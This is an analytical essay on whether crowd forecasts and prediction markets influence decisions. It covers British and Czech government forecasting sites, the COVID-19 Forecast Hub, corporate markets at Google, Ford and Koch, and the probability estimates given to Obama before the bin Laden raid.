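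The site's users had made more than 10,000 forecasts by April 2021, and Ciocca and colleagues report 19,000 by that November, so the monthly rate had risen by about half. By February 2023 the site had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), the American public platform, which was then starting a joint project with it. Most users took little part in the first year, though. Only about 200 forecasted regularly, and the average across all users was about eight forecasts each.

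### What British officials did with the forecasts

Officials hoped to use the site to find people they could turn to in a crisis, and to draw on knowledge from outside Britain's small pool of full-time analysts. They also wanted to use it to find subjects that analysts were neglecting, because COVID-19 was taking up so much of the government's attention.

The best public example of influence concerns one of these neglected subjects, Mozambique. In October 2020 the site asked a question about the country, and the answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. According to The Economist, this prompted others to look more closely at Mozambique, and the higher estimate later proved right. Public betting markets rarely give this kind of early warning, but Cosmic Bazaar's organisers could put an obscure question to 200 regular forecasters whenever they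 liked.

But it is unclear from the account who looked more closely, or whether they rewrote an assessment or changed a plan. The account also covers only one success, and it comes from an article that drew on people involved in the programme. According to the same article, the site's insights were "trickling into policy teams" working on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism, but it doesn't describe anything those teams did differently. Two years later Adam Russell, a scientist at the University of Maryland laboratory that ran INFER, said that both platforms had had a positive impact on policy and decision-making, but he gave no example either.

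No public evidence shows that a Cosmic Bazaar forecast changed a formal intelligence assessment or a minister's decision. Such evidence could exist but be secret, since an assessment citing the site would normally be classified. Still, the programme's supporters had good reason to publicise any success they could safely describe, as they did with Mozambique.

The site's accuracy is almost as hard to judge. Charlie Edwards, who was training British analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so forecasters were "incredibly accurate". The best 20 of 1,300 forecasters will look impressive partly through luck, and their scores don't show how accurate the whole crowd was. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, noted that the results were not public and it was probably too early to assess the programme's impact.

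Ciocca and colleagues nevertheless presented Cosmic Bazaar as a success for the United States to copy. They praised its "wide use throughout the U.K. government", but they meant that many officials made forecasts there, which is little evidence that anyone acted on them. They also suggested that the site's perceived success was one reason their interviewees were optimistic about a US platform.

British reporting standards may also have limited the forecasts' influence. On PHIA's scale of verbal terms, "likely" covers roughly 55% to 75%, so a report could still call a coup "likely" after the crowd's forecast rose from 56% to 74%, and readers would not see the change unless the analyst explained it. Participation was voluntary, and there is no public evidence of a rule requiring analysts to cite the crowd's forecasts or explain why they disagreed with them.

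Cosmic Bazaar has since ended. Ingber reports this in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, after interviewing Adam Siegel, whose company, Cultivate Labs, wrote the software. The site was still running in February 2023, when it began asking its forecasters the same questions as INFER, on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. INFER closed its side of that project on 1 January 2024. Cosmic Bazaar's closure shows that having an official owner didn't guarantee the programme's survival, but since the reason for it isn't clear, it doesn't show that officials found the forecasts useless.

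The work may restart at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research organisation that already has a crowd forecasting programme. The programme produces a podcast, *The Assessment*, in which experts critique an AI-generated probability. Its host, Charlie Edwards, shares his name with a former director of PHIA. If they are the same person, the expertise may have left with an advocate of forecasting instead of staying in the office he ran. An outside institute could publish its results more freely than the Cabinet Office, but it would be further from the staff who write assessments.

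### Writing questions with the people who need answers

Officials often ask questions too broad for a site like Cosmic Bazaar to score, such as whether China will become more aggressive. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, suggested using conditional forecasts to address them. Forecasters would estimate how likely China is to seize an island by a certain date if it is becoming more aggressive, and how likely if it is not.

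Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials think there is a 40% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. Forecasters put the chance of a seizure at 10% if it is and 2% if it isn't. If China then seizes an island, the chance that it is becoming more aggressive rises to

(0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02) = 77%

If the date passes without a seizure, the chance falls only to about 38%, because a seizure was unlikely either way. So forecasters would need several such questions to tell officials much about China's intentions. Somebody would also have to choose events that are both informative and likely enough to matter.

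A Czech trial called FORPOL (Forecasting for Policy), run by the non-profit Czech Priorities, tried to get relevant questions by writing them with ministries and other public bodies. The organisers found that these partners kept proposing questions about the distant future, and that nearly every question would have been long-term without constant effort to prevent it. Officials have less reason to act on a distant risk, and a tournament cannot score forecasts until the answers are known. Working with the ministries therefore produced questions that interested them but did not necessarily bear on a decision they faced.

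The forecasters cared who would use their answers. After interviewing the best of them, the organisers concluded that regular feedback from institutions matters because it shows people that someone is listening. But apart from a few badly designed questions, the organisers saw no significant differences in turnout or accuracy that they could attribute to a question's relevance. They also often felt that officials needed help working out how one policy affects another, which could have been a separate project. These lessons are useful for running a tournament, but they don't show that a ministry changed a policy.

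Other European programmes also start with the people who will use the forecasts. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, holds workshops where government staff discuss a strategic question, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank. The staff choose events that would indicate how the situation is developing, and the foundation turns some of these into forecasting questions. On Glimt, a Swedish site, members of the public answer questions from Ukrainian officials. Siegel told Ingber that Kyiv uses the results in some of its analysis of public information.

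If so, Glimt's forecasts have got further into official work than Cosmic Bazaar's are publicly known to have. That makes sense, because the officials who receive Glimt's answers asked the questions and are fighting a war. However, Siegel's company sells forecasting software, so he has an interest in presenting it as useful. He also thinks Russia is trying to corrupt Glimt's forecasts. Cosmic Bazaar reduced that danger by admitting only government staff and allies.

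### How the COVID-19 ensemble worked

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had a clearer timetable and a much better public record. Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran it with the CDC, which had organised influenza forecasting contests for years. More than 90 research groups contributed in 2020. Each week they submitted forecasts of deaths, cases or hospital admissions in a standard format, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast, called an "ensemble".

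An ensemble combines the outputs of models instead of people's stated beliefs, so it is not quite a crowd forecast in the usual sense. But people choose each model's assumptions and often adjust its results, and the statistical reason for combining models is the same as for combining people's forecasts.

Each group gave probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. For example, a group might give a 50% chance of fewer than 100 deaths in a state the following week and a 97.5% chance of fewer than 140. The Hub at first averaged the groups' figures at each probability level, but from late July 2020 it used the median instead.

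Suppose five models' central estimates are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 400 deaths. The average is 156, but the median is 100. If the 400 comes from a data error, using the median protects the forecast from it. But if the fifth group has correctly noticed that a new variant is spreading, the forecast loses most of that group's warning.

To score these ranges, the Hub used a measure that rewards forecasters for being precise but punishes them for being wrong. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

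width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside it

For a 95% range of 80 to 140 deaths, α is 0.05. If 120 people die, the penalty is the width of the range, 60. If 150 die, it is 60 + (2/0.05) × (150 − 140), or 460. A group could avoid misses by always giving a range of 0 to 1,000, but its penalty would be 1,000 every week. The Hub's full score combined these penalties for several ranges with the error in the central estimate.

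### Good forecasts of deaths, poor warnings of new waves

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared the ensemble with 27 individual models from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster of weekly deaths, both nationally and by state. Individual models sometimes beat it, but their performance varied widely between places and periods. Only two thirds of them beat a simple baseline that projected the latest figure forward.

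This is stronger evidence for combining forecasts than the intelligence studies provide. The researchers had many more outcomes to score, and the models produced explicit numbers, so nobody had to infer probabilities from vague prose. An official in 2020 could not have known which model would do best the following month, and with the ensemble she did not have to guess.

But deaths were easier to predict than cases, because most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next few weeks have already caught it. For the same reason, a forecast of deaths comes too late to prevent many of them. It can help a hospital or mortuary prepare, but an official deciding whether to close restaurants needs to know whether infections are about to rise.

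The case forecasts were least reliable when officials most needed them. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Ensembles again did better than other approaches, and most models beat the baseline. But when cases were rising quickly in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. Officials who planned for the top of the range would have been unprepared more often than not.

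Combining forecasts could not solve this problem because the models tended to be wrong at the same time. They relied on similar data, which still largely reflected the previous trend when a new wave began. In 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts for two to four weeks ahead, after too many case counts had fallen outside the forecast ranges. The Hub kept collecting the forecasts so researchers could study them.

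The decision was sensible, and the agency could make it only because the Hub tracked the forecasts' accuracy. The CDC might instead have published wider ranges, but these could have been too wide to help officials much. The episode also suggests that public health had not solved the forecasting problem. At a September 2021 conference that Ciocca and colleagues helped to organise, public health experts were more confident about predicting outbreaks than about getting officials to listen, but officials had good reason to be wary of case forecasts that year.

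Human judgment might have helped with cases. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts by researchers and volunteers with those of a model ensemble. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. People may have been better at allowing for things the models left out, such as a new restriction or a change in behaviour. But the crowd was overconfident, and two countries are too few to show that it would have predicted America's turning points.

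### Virginia and the search for decisions

Virginia is the clearest case of a US state seeking crowd forecasts for its own planning. From 2021, its health department worked with the forecasting site Metaculus and the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute, which modelled the epidemic for the state. In a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe, people forecast the course of the epidemic there. According to Metaculus, the results went into the health department's planning sessions, and other state and local officials also received them.

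This arrangement solved several problems that US intelligence had. The forecasts concerned the state's own population, and a team that already advised the department could explain them. A crowd can also estimate things that an epidemic model has to assume, such as how many people will accept a vaccine. Virginia is therefore a partial exception to institutions' general lack of interest in Metaculus. But including a forecast in a planning session shows only that officials could consider it. There is no public example of the state moving staff, buying supplies or changing a rule because the crowd's number differed from its own.

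There is also little evidence about hospitals' use of the forecasts. The Hub predicted admissions, and a hospital could in principle use those predictions to schedule staff or postpone operations. But they covered whole states, and a hospital manager needs predictions for one hospital. Local models were better suited to that, and a manager who also looked at the national ensemble would seldom have recorded how much it affected their decisions.

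| | Cosmic Bazaar | FORPOL | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Keep Virginia Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | PHIA, in the Cabinet Office | Czech Priorities, with public bodies | University laboratory, with the CDC | Metaculus, with the state and its modellers |
| Schedule | Questions always open, no known reporting date | Tournament | Weekly publication | Tournament, with results sent to planning sessions |
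| Linked decision | None known | Depended on the partner | None fixed | State planning, with no known trigger |
| Public record of accuracy | None | Limited, as long-term questions stayed open | Detailed | Scores for individual questions |
| Best evidence of use | Closer attention to Mozambique | Ministries helped write questions | CDC published it | Discussed in planning sessions |

Official backing helped forecasts reach people with power. The CDC's weekly publication also made the ensemble part of official work, which rarely happened with forecasts from the US classified market. But none of the four programmes had a rule for what an official would do if a forecast passed a certain level.

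### Forecasts tied to a choice

Other pandemic forecasts were more closely tied to decisions. One of the Hub's contributors, the DELPHI model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped the drug company Janssen choose sites for its COVID-19 vaccine trial. A trial finishes sooner in places where many people are about to be exposed to the virus, so Janssen needed a forecast of where infections would be high months later, and a poor one would have delayed the trial.

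Austin, Texas, based its alert system on hospital admissions. University of Texas researchers used a model to calculate how many daily admissions should trigger tighter restrictions to keep the city from running out of intensive care beds. Officials could then watch admissions instead of interpreting a new forecast each week. They could still depart from the threshold, but it was public, so anyone could see when they did.

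In September 2023, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines met to vote on whether to recommend an updated COVID-19 vaccine for everyone or only for people at higher risk. At the meeting, it saw projections from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project whose ensemble combined several teams' estimates of hospital admissions and deaths under the policies the committee was considering.

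The committee voted 13 to 1 to recommend the vaccine for everyone aged six months and over. It also had evidence on safety, effectiveness and cost, and it might have voted the same way without the projections.

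## Prediction markets inside Google, Ford and other firms

Companies ought to find crowd forecasts easier to use than governments do. They can ask staff about their own sales and deadlines, learn the answers within weeks, and change a plan without persuading a minister. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* lists 27 organisations that have used prediction markets, including Microsoft, Intel and Siemens. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote this review in October 2021 for Upstart, a lending company that was considering forecasting methods. They found that the markets had a good published record of accuracy but that most firms had used them only briefly, and they advised Upstart against starting one.

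### What the staff forecast

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a private American company that refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and fibres. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compares each firm's market with its own experts. The version published in 2015 calls Koch "Firm X". Bo Cowgill had helped to set up Google's market before he became an economist, so he was partly assessing his own work.

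Google's traders mostly bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Ford's traders forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models and which proposed features would appeal to focus groups. Koch asked about things outside its control that affected its business, from US unemployment to the price of spandex in China.

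| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
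| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

### How much better than the experts?

Ford provides the fairest comparison. A professional forecaster there predicted each model's weekly sales 11 days before the week began, and the company used such forecasts to plan purchasing and production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each official forecast with the market's forecast from just before it came out. Ford guarded its official forecasts closely, so few traders could have copied them. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as this about one time in ten.

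The expert also knew things that the traders did not. The researchers found that the best combination of the two forecasts gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert a weight of 0.38, so Ford would have done better to use both than to replace one with the other.

Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with their markets, so the researchers inferred an expert's forecast at each firm from how that expert had set up the questions. For a market on new Gmail users, for example, the product manager might divide the possible totals into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of the third range is then roughly the manager's central forecast. Within a day of opening, both firms' markets did better than these forecasts, by margins too large to put down to chance. However, a manager helping to set up a staff market may not have tried as hard as a forecaster whose firm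 uses the forecasts to decide how many trucks to build. The traders could also see the manager's ranges and improve on them.

Ford's market had a 26% lower squared error than its expert, which means its typical error was about 14% lower. If the expert typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 860. At Koch the typical error fell by only 4% or 5%. Improvements of this size can be worth a lot to a firm that makes thousands of decisions using such forecasts, but a manager would struggle to notice them from week to week.

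### Hopeful prices

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google's traders were too optimistic about the company, overpricing outcomes that were good for it by about 10 percentage points. The bias was much larger on questions with two possible answers, where the good outcome traded at 46% on average but happened only about 20% of the time, counting each trade once. Google told its teams to set goals that they would meet 65% of the time, so even these prices were below the official target.

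The later paper found that optimism was strongest about whether projects would finish on time, and found no clear optimism about product quality or demand. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, perhaps because they wanted to impress management or believed in their work. New employees were optimistic too, perhaps because they mistook deadlines for forecasts. Mood also affected prices. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, the prices of bets on good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points, then soon fell back.

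By the end of the period studied, the bias had essentially disappeared. Experienced traders made money by betting against the optimists, and traders who lost money tended to stop. A firm that judged its market on the first few months would therefore have underestimated the market.

Ford's market on car features had no time to improve in this way. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only its first 15 days, when features with mixed support among the staff looked like promising bets but almost always failed with the focus groups. Ford later ran versions that paid out according to the market's own final price, which gave traders little reason to think about customers. If everyone expects a final price of 70, they will trade at 70, whatever car buyers want.

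Even so, Ford is one of the clearest public examples of a firm acting on its prediction market. In a 2011 press release, the company said it had decided against a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in the features market. The market's bias makes this decision easier to defend, because a feature that even over-optimistic traders rate poorly is probably a bad idea. But Ford was publicising its own innovation, and it might have dropped both features anyway after the focus groups.

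### Google's first market

A group of Google employees started the company's first market, Prophit, in the time Google gave them for their own projects. Each quarter they gave every trader the same amount of play money, called Goobles, and opened 25 to 30 questions. The market had no automated market maker, but several employees wrote trading robots that sometimes filled that role. About 30% of the questions were for fun, such as how good the next *Star Wars* film would be. The fun questions seem to have helped, since trading on them and on the serious questions rose and fell together.

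At the end of the quarter, the organisers turned Goobles into raffle tickets. This rewarded people for good judgment without tempting them to gamble. If the richest trader won everything, someone in fiftieth place would have nothing to lose by betting all her Goobles on an unlikely outcome. In a raffle, doubling her Goobles only doubles her chance of a prize, so a bet is worth making only if the price is wrong.

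Cowgill and colleagues also used the records to trace how opinions spread. People who shared an office made the most similar trades, and the similarity fell with distance along the same floor. Trades by people on different floors of the same building were no more similar than trades by people in different cities. Employees moved offices about every 90 days, and the researchers used these moves to rule out the explanation that Google had seated like-minded people together.

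A firm therefore gets less independent evidence from ten traders in one corridor than from ten in different buildings. Prophit's traders were also unrepresentative. They were more likely than other staff to be programmers, to work near the centre of the main campus, and to belong to email lists about investing or poker.

Prophit's forecasts reached people with power. Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website, and the markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. The forecasts may have changed one decision. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave it very poor odds of succeeding. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," a senior executive joked at a company-wide meeting. Management had looked into the problem, changed its plans for the team and decided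 more firmly what kind of candidate it wanted, and it made the hire that quarter.

After six failures, Google's leaders might have done the same without a market. Still, this is better evidence than most government programmes can offer, because an executive publicly cited the forecast when explaining a change of plan. Other managers may have used the forecasts less visibly. *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, 'Star Wars' Success* (Harrison, 2008) reported that managers referred to the results in strategy meetings, but the opening of the article mentions no decision that followed.

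The hiring story also shows a weakness in the design. In an online discussion of Google's markets, mfro's *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, one reader pointed out that the people who had correctly expected another failure lost their bets because executives acted on the warning. DARPA faced the same problem with coups. If traders often lost bets this way, the well-informed ones would avoid any question that management could influence. The organisers could have reduced the problem by settling some bets before executives saw the prices, or by cancelling bets when management announced a new plan.

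According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Sources disagree about when it ended. Google later gave its dates as 2005 to 2007, but Harrison described it as active in July 2008. The published abstract of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), a history by Dan Schwarz, says it was abandoned in 2011. The abstract adds that legal and political trouble over online gambling had blocked a plan to open Prophit to the public. Cowgill left Google's full-time staff in 2009, which is consistent with the project depending on a few enthusiasts. Like the US intelligence market, Prophit had no office with a lasting duty to keep it going.

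### Google's second market

In 2020, when nobody knew how the pandemic would affect their work, Schwarz and other Google employees started a new market called Gleangen. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, about seven times as many people as had traded on Prophit in its first two and a half years. The questions covered COVID-19, engineering milestones and trends in technology. An employee could say with one click that a forecast was too high or too low, or enter a range and a level of confidence. The software turned these answers into offers to buy or sell and matched people who disagreed.

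Anyone at Google could propose a question for Gleangen. Most people write questions whose answers are open to dispute, so a team of moderators checked each one and rewrote it where necessary. Participants traded with play money and competed for places on a leaderboard. Schwarz also got permission to offer prizes such as iPads.

Schwarz and Taylor judged Gleangen "fairly accurate" on its first 200 probability questions. Their article was an advertisement for Google's cloud services, and Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the prices in its chart were visibly inaccurate, though the unlabeled chart made it hard to tell in which direction. Gleangen's accuracy is less certain than Prophit's because no outside researcher has published a comparison of its forecasts with those of Google's own experts.

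The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives were paying much attention to Gleangen. They may not have known what executives read, and the market was less than two years old. But in August 2024 its team was still trying to make it a useful source of information for senior management, according to a passage from Schwarz's history quoted in the online discussion. Many employees consulted its forecasts of when they would have to return to the office, and a few used other forecasts to make career decisions. An employee deciding whether to renew a lease near the office can act on such a forecast without anyone's permission.

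The market has nevertheless survived. Schwarz still called it Google's current market in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). A market can therefore last for years and attract thousands of people without being much use to the executives it was meant to inform.

### What happened at the other firms

Hewlett-Packard and academics at the California Institute of Technology ran a market that forecast printer sales better than the company's usual process did. Yagudin and colleagues found that the company seems to have stopped using markets when the collaboration ended. At Siemens, traders concluded that a software project would certainly be late when the standard planning tools still suggested it could finish on time. Such a disagreement ought to change a manager's plan, but Yagudin and colleagues don't say in their review whether it did.

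Microsoft employees wrote a frank internal document about where prediction markets had helped and where they had not. The markets' successes included forecasting how long work would take and how outside reviewers would rate a product. People who had worked on different parts of the product could each contribute to the ratings forecast. Sempere nonetheless counts Microsoft among the firms that tried markets but did not adopt them.

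The fate of the markets at Ford and Koch is less clear. The Ford data end in December 2010, except for the later markets with the flawed payout rule. Koch's market was still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote in September 2013, more than five years after it opened, and hardly anyone had dropped out. The review lists both firms among past users without stating whether or when they stopped.

A firm that profits from a market might keep quiet about it, so abandonment may be less common than it appears from the public record. Yagudin and colleagues doubt that such a secret would last, because employees who had seen a very useful tool would take the idea to their next employer. They also distrust the favorable academic literature, because researchers gain from presenting markets as promising and those who lose interest seldom publish their reasons. The early markets may also have succeeded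 because the alternatives were weak. Firms can now buy software that forecasts sales much better than the methods of the 1990s did.

Yagudin and colleagues say that they are much surer that markets fail to catch on than of any particular reason why.

### Were the questions any use to managers?

Some forecasts leave a manager with nothing to change. The review gives the example of a project that is likely to miss its deadline, where the manager may already be doing everything possible to catch up. More accurate sales forecasts are valuable to a carmaker that has to order parts, but less so to a company whose sales staff will try to sell as much as they can anyway.

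Schwarz thinks the questions on Gleangen were often the wrong ones. One was whether Google would add large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Gmail by spring 2023. He thinks Google's executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. They had other ways to find out about Gmail and could influence the outcome.

That is a good criticism, but a staff market is attractive largely because employees have private knowledge about their own projects, and they know much less about Microsoft's. They may still be good at weighing public information about a rival. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review which found that laboratory markets absorbed public information much better than private information. If that also holds inside companies, questions about competitors may be the better choice.

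In *My Conversation with Hal Varian* (Cowen, 2019), Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, discussed the failings of the company's first market and gave a legal reason why Google avoided its most valuable questions. If a few executives planning to buy another company opened a market on whether the deal would succeed, he said, "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider", and US securities law restricts insiders from trading the company's shares. Google therefore struggled to find questions that mattered to the company but revealed nothing important to investors. Cowgill and Zitzewitz confirm that Google decided against markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

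Koch fits Varian's explanation well. It has no publicly traded shares, it limited its market to 58 people, and it kept the market going for years. But most of its questions concerned public events, so even a listed company could have asked them. Varian's explanation also covers only why Google's market was less useful than it could have been, not why executives ignored the forecasts it did produce, including Gleangen's about COVID-19.

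### The cost of good questions

Even a relevant question takes work to write. A firm might want to know whether a product launch will succeed, but traders need to know exactly what counts as success, who will measure it and when. If someone loses a bet because of a technicality, she may not trade again. An organiser can avoid arguments by asking about downloads in the first week, but that question may be less useful to the firm, which is the same trade-off between rigour and relevance as in the intelligence tournaments.

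Schwarz told Collier that writing, running and settling good questions is one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting. Most questions are too trivial because a good forecaster can find the answer in half an hour and learns nothing from further research. He prefers questions on which careful people keep changing their minds as they learn more. These take longer to write and to answer, so better questions make a market more expensive.

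The main expense is employees' time. Yagudin and colleagues roughly guessed that Google's first market cost about $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Even $50,000 is half the most the organisers could have spent on prizes over the ten quarters that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Traders may also think about their bets when they should be working, since a price can move at any moment. A prediction poll is less distracting because people can update their forecasts every week or two.

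These costs could easily persuade a firm to stop, particularly if its forecasts improve too little for anyone to notice. But they don't explain why Google's executives seem to have made little use of Gleangen's forecasts. Google paid for the platform and for moderators, who made the questions precise but couldn't make senior managers care about them.

### Winners and losers

The review also lists ways a market might damage morale. Firms usually try to make everyone feel committed to a plan, while a market gives some people a stake in the plan's failure. A market also produces a public list of winners, and if most of them are engineers who enjoy probability, other staff may see the prizes as another way to reward favourites. Yagudin thought this risk was reason enough for Upstart to avoid a company-wide market.

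Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that one reason managers might not want a prediction market is that it could make their staff less optimistic. Employees who believe in a doubtful project may work harder on it, so a firm might lose more from their disappointment than it gains from an accurate forecast.

The three firms' records contain little evidence that prediction markets cause serious harm. At Koch, 57 of the 58 people invited took part, and they kept trading even though the firm publicised the best performers. Google's losing traders tended to stop, which improved the forecasts and did no obvious damage. But both groups had chosen to trade, and neither study measured the morale of colleagues who saw the prices of their projects fall. And Koch's traders were betting on commodity prices and elections, so nobody there saw colleagues bet that their work would fail.

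### Did managers want to keep their excuses?

Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's market, thinks firms avoid prediction markets because the forecasts make it harder for managers to hide their motives. Managers say they want the best decision for the company, but they also want to protect their allies and their own reputations. In an example of his that Yagudin and colleagues quote, the chair of a hiring committee claims to want the best candidate for the company but prefers a decent one who will support her faction. A market on which candidate would perform best would take away "the flexibility to pretend to do A while really doing B".

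The same is true of forecasts about deadlines. When a project fails, its manager can usually say that nobody could have seen the trouble coming, but she can't say so if the staff market had shown a 15% chance of success for three months. She has the same reason to dislike the forecast as the intelligence official who fears blame for a missed attack, except that her own subordinates may have produced it.

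The best evidence for Hanson's view comes from four companies that Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of but don't name. At each, senior management shut down or limited an internal market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects later became a well-known debacle. If low value or high cost were the whole explanation, managers would have had no particular reason to act just after the bad news.

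But four anonymous cases are a weak basis for a general rule. Nobody has counted how many markets produced bad news and stayed open, and in Google's hiring case an executive joked about a humiliating forecast and then acted on it. The shutdowns may also have had more innocent causes. Senior managers may already have known about the problems, in which case the market would mainly have lowered staff morale. Or, like Varian, they may have worried about inside information, which includes news that a major project is about to fail.

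Sempere prefers explanations based on cost and poor performance. He points out that firms buy specialised software to forecast sales or staff turnover. If managers hated accurate forecasts, they should resist these products too. He also argues that Google and Microsoft would already be using markets if they were worth the trouble. This second argument is weak, because Google employees had started Gleangen the year before he wrote. The executives' lack of interest partly supports him, however.

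The argument about software is better, but a manager can usually read a software forecast in private and decide whom to tell, whereas everyone sees a market's forecast at once. This suggests a narrower version of Hanson's view, in which managers can tolerate an accurate forecast unless their bosses and staff can see it too. That would explain why Koch's market lasted, since a bad forecast of the oil price embarrasses nobody at Koch. It would also give Schwarz another reason to prefer questions about competitors, which he says avoid almost all of the "moral mazes" that managers face over their own projects.

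### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the evidence fits several explanations. Koch's market may have lasted because its questions were useful, because they threatened nobody, because the firm has no public shareholders, or because a senior manager in strategic planning had started it and wanted the results. That manager also hoped to teach colleagues to think in probabilities, so he had a reason to continue even when a forecast didn't help.

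An experiment could separate some of these causes. Before a market opens, each project manager would write down what she would do if the probability of meeting the deadline fell below, say, 30%. If most managers could think of nothing, the questions were not worth asking. The organisers would then show half the forecasts only to the project's manager and the other half to the whole company. The explanations make different predictions:

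| Explanation | What the experiment would probably show |
|---|---|
| Questions of little value | Few managers can name an action, and private and public forecasts go equally unused |
| Cost of questions and trading | Managers use the forecasts, but the savings are smaller than the cost of staff time |
| Harm to morale | Teams with public forecasts lose more staff or report less commitment |
| Managers protecting their excuses | Managers act on private forecasts but dispute or try to remove public ones |

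The last two would be the hardest to separate, because a manager who wants to hide a bad forecast can say she is protecting her team's morale. The organisers would need to survey the teams instead of relying on the manager's word.

One firm may be too small to test whether having a prediction market for a goal changes the results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals would get a market, but they gave up after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals to detect any effect of a plausible size. Several firms would have to pool their results to run such a test.

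The companies that sell market software could provide evidence more cheaply. Ford and Koch both used a supplier called Inkling Markets, and many other firms have used automated market makers of the same type. For each client, a supplier could record when the market closed, whether its founder had just left, whether trading had dwindled, and what the latest prices implied about management's projects. If Hanson is right, closures should cluster after bad forecasts about those projects, even when trading is still active and the founder is still there. The records would have to include markets that stayed open after bad forecasts, which the four cases that Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe do not include.

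## How officials respond to a probability: the bin Laden estimates and later experiments

Few officials or executives leave a record of how they reacted to a forecast. The best-documented exception is President Barack Obama's 2011 decision to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama heard several estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there, complained that they confused him, and ordered the raid. Nobody had combined the estimates into a crowd forecast, so he had to make sense of them himself. Later experiments on how officials handle probabilities provide better evidence than this single case.

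### What the advisers told Obama

The CIA had followed an associate of bin Laden to a compound designed so that nobody could see in, but it had no photograph of bin Laden there. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected the estimates that advisers reportedly gave at a meeting in March 2011:

| Source | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
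| "John", who led the CIA team searching for him | 95% |
| Most of the people who gave a figure | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| A "red team" whose job was to challenge the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Other accounts give different figures. Kompas (2011) reported that John gave estimates as high as 80% when the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, polled the people at the table. In BTPM NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012), the journalist Mark Bowden put the lowest estimate at 20%. According to Time, officials told Obama at the final meeting that the likelihood was 50% to 80%. Some people may have changed their minds between meetings, so the usually cited range of 40% to 95% is only approximate.

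Morell thought the advisers, who had all seen the same intelligence, disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which he considered much stronger than the case for Abbottabad. According to Rediff (2012), he said he would not have gone above 60% even if a human source had told the CIA directly that bin Laden was there. Taken literally, this means that such a report would not have raised his estimate, so his 60% may have reflected a general distrust of these cases more than the evidence for this one.

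### Averaging the estimates

Obama told his advisers the odds were 50-50 and called the decision "a flip of the coin", according to UPI (2012). In an interview a few days after the raid, he described it as a "55/45 situation" (The American Presidency Project, *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"*, 2011).

If the four main estimates deserve equal weight, their average is

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 69%

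Using 20% as the lowest figure reduces the average only to 64%. To get 50% from the original four estimates, Obama would have had to give the red team's about 74% of the weight and divide the rest equally among the others. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the red team's estimate deserved less weight than the others, because the team was told to be sceptical. They suspect that Obama leaned towards caution or defaulted to 50%, as many people do with a complicated question.

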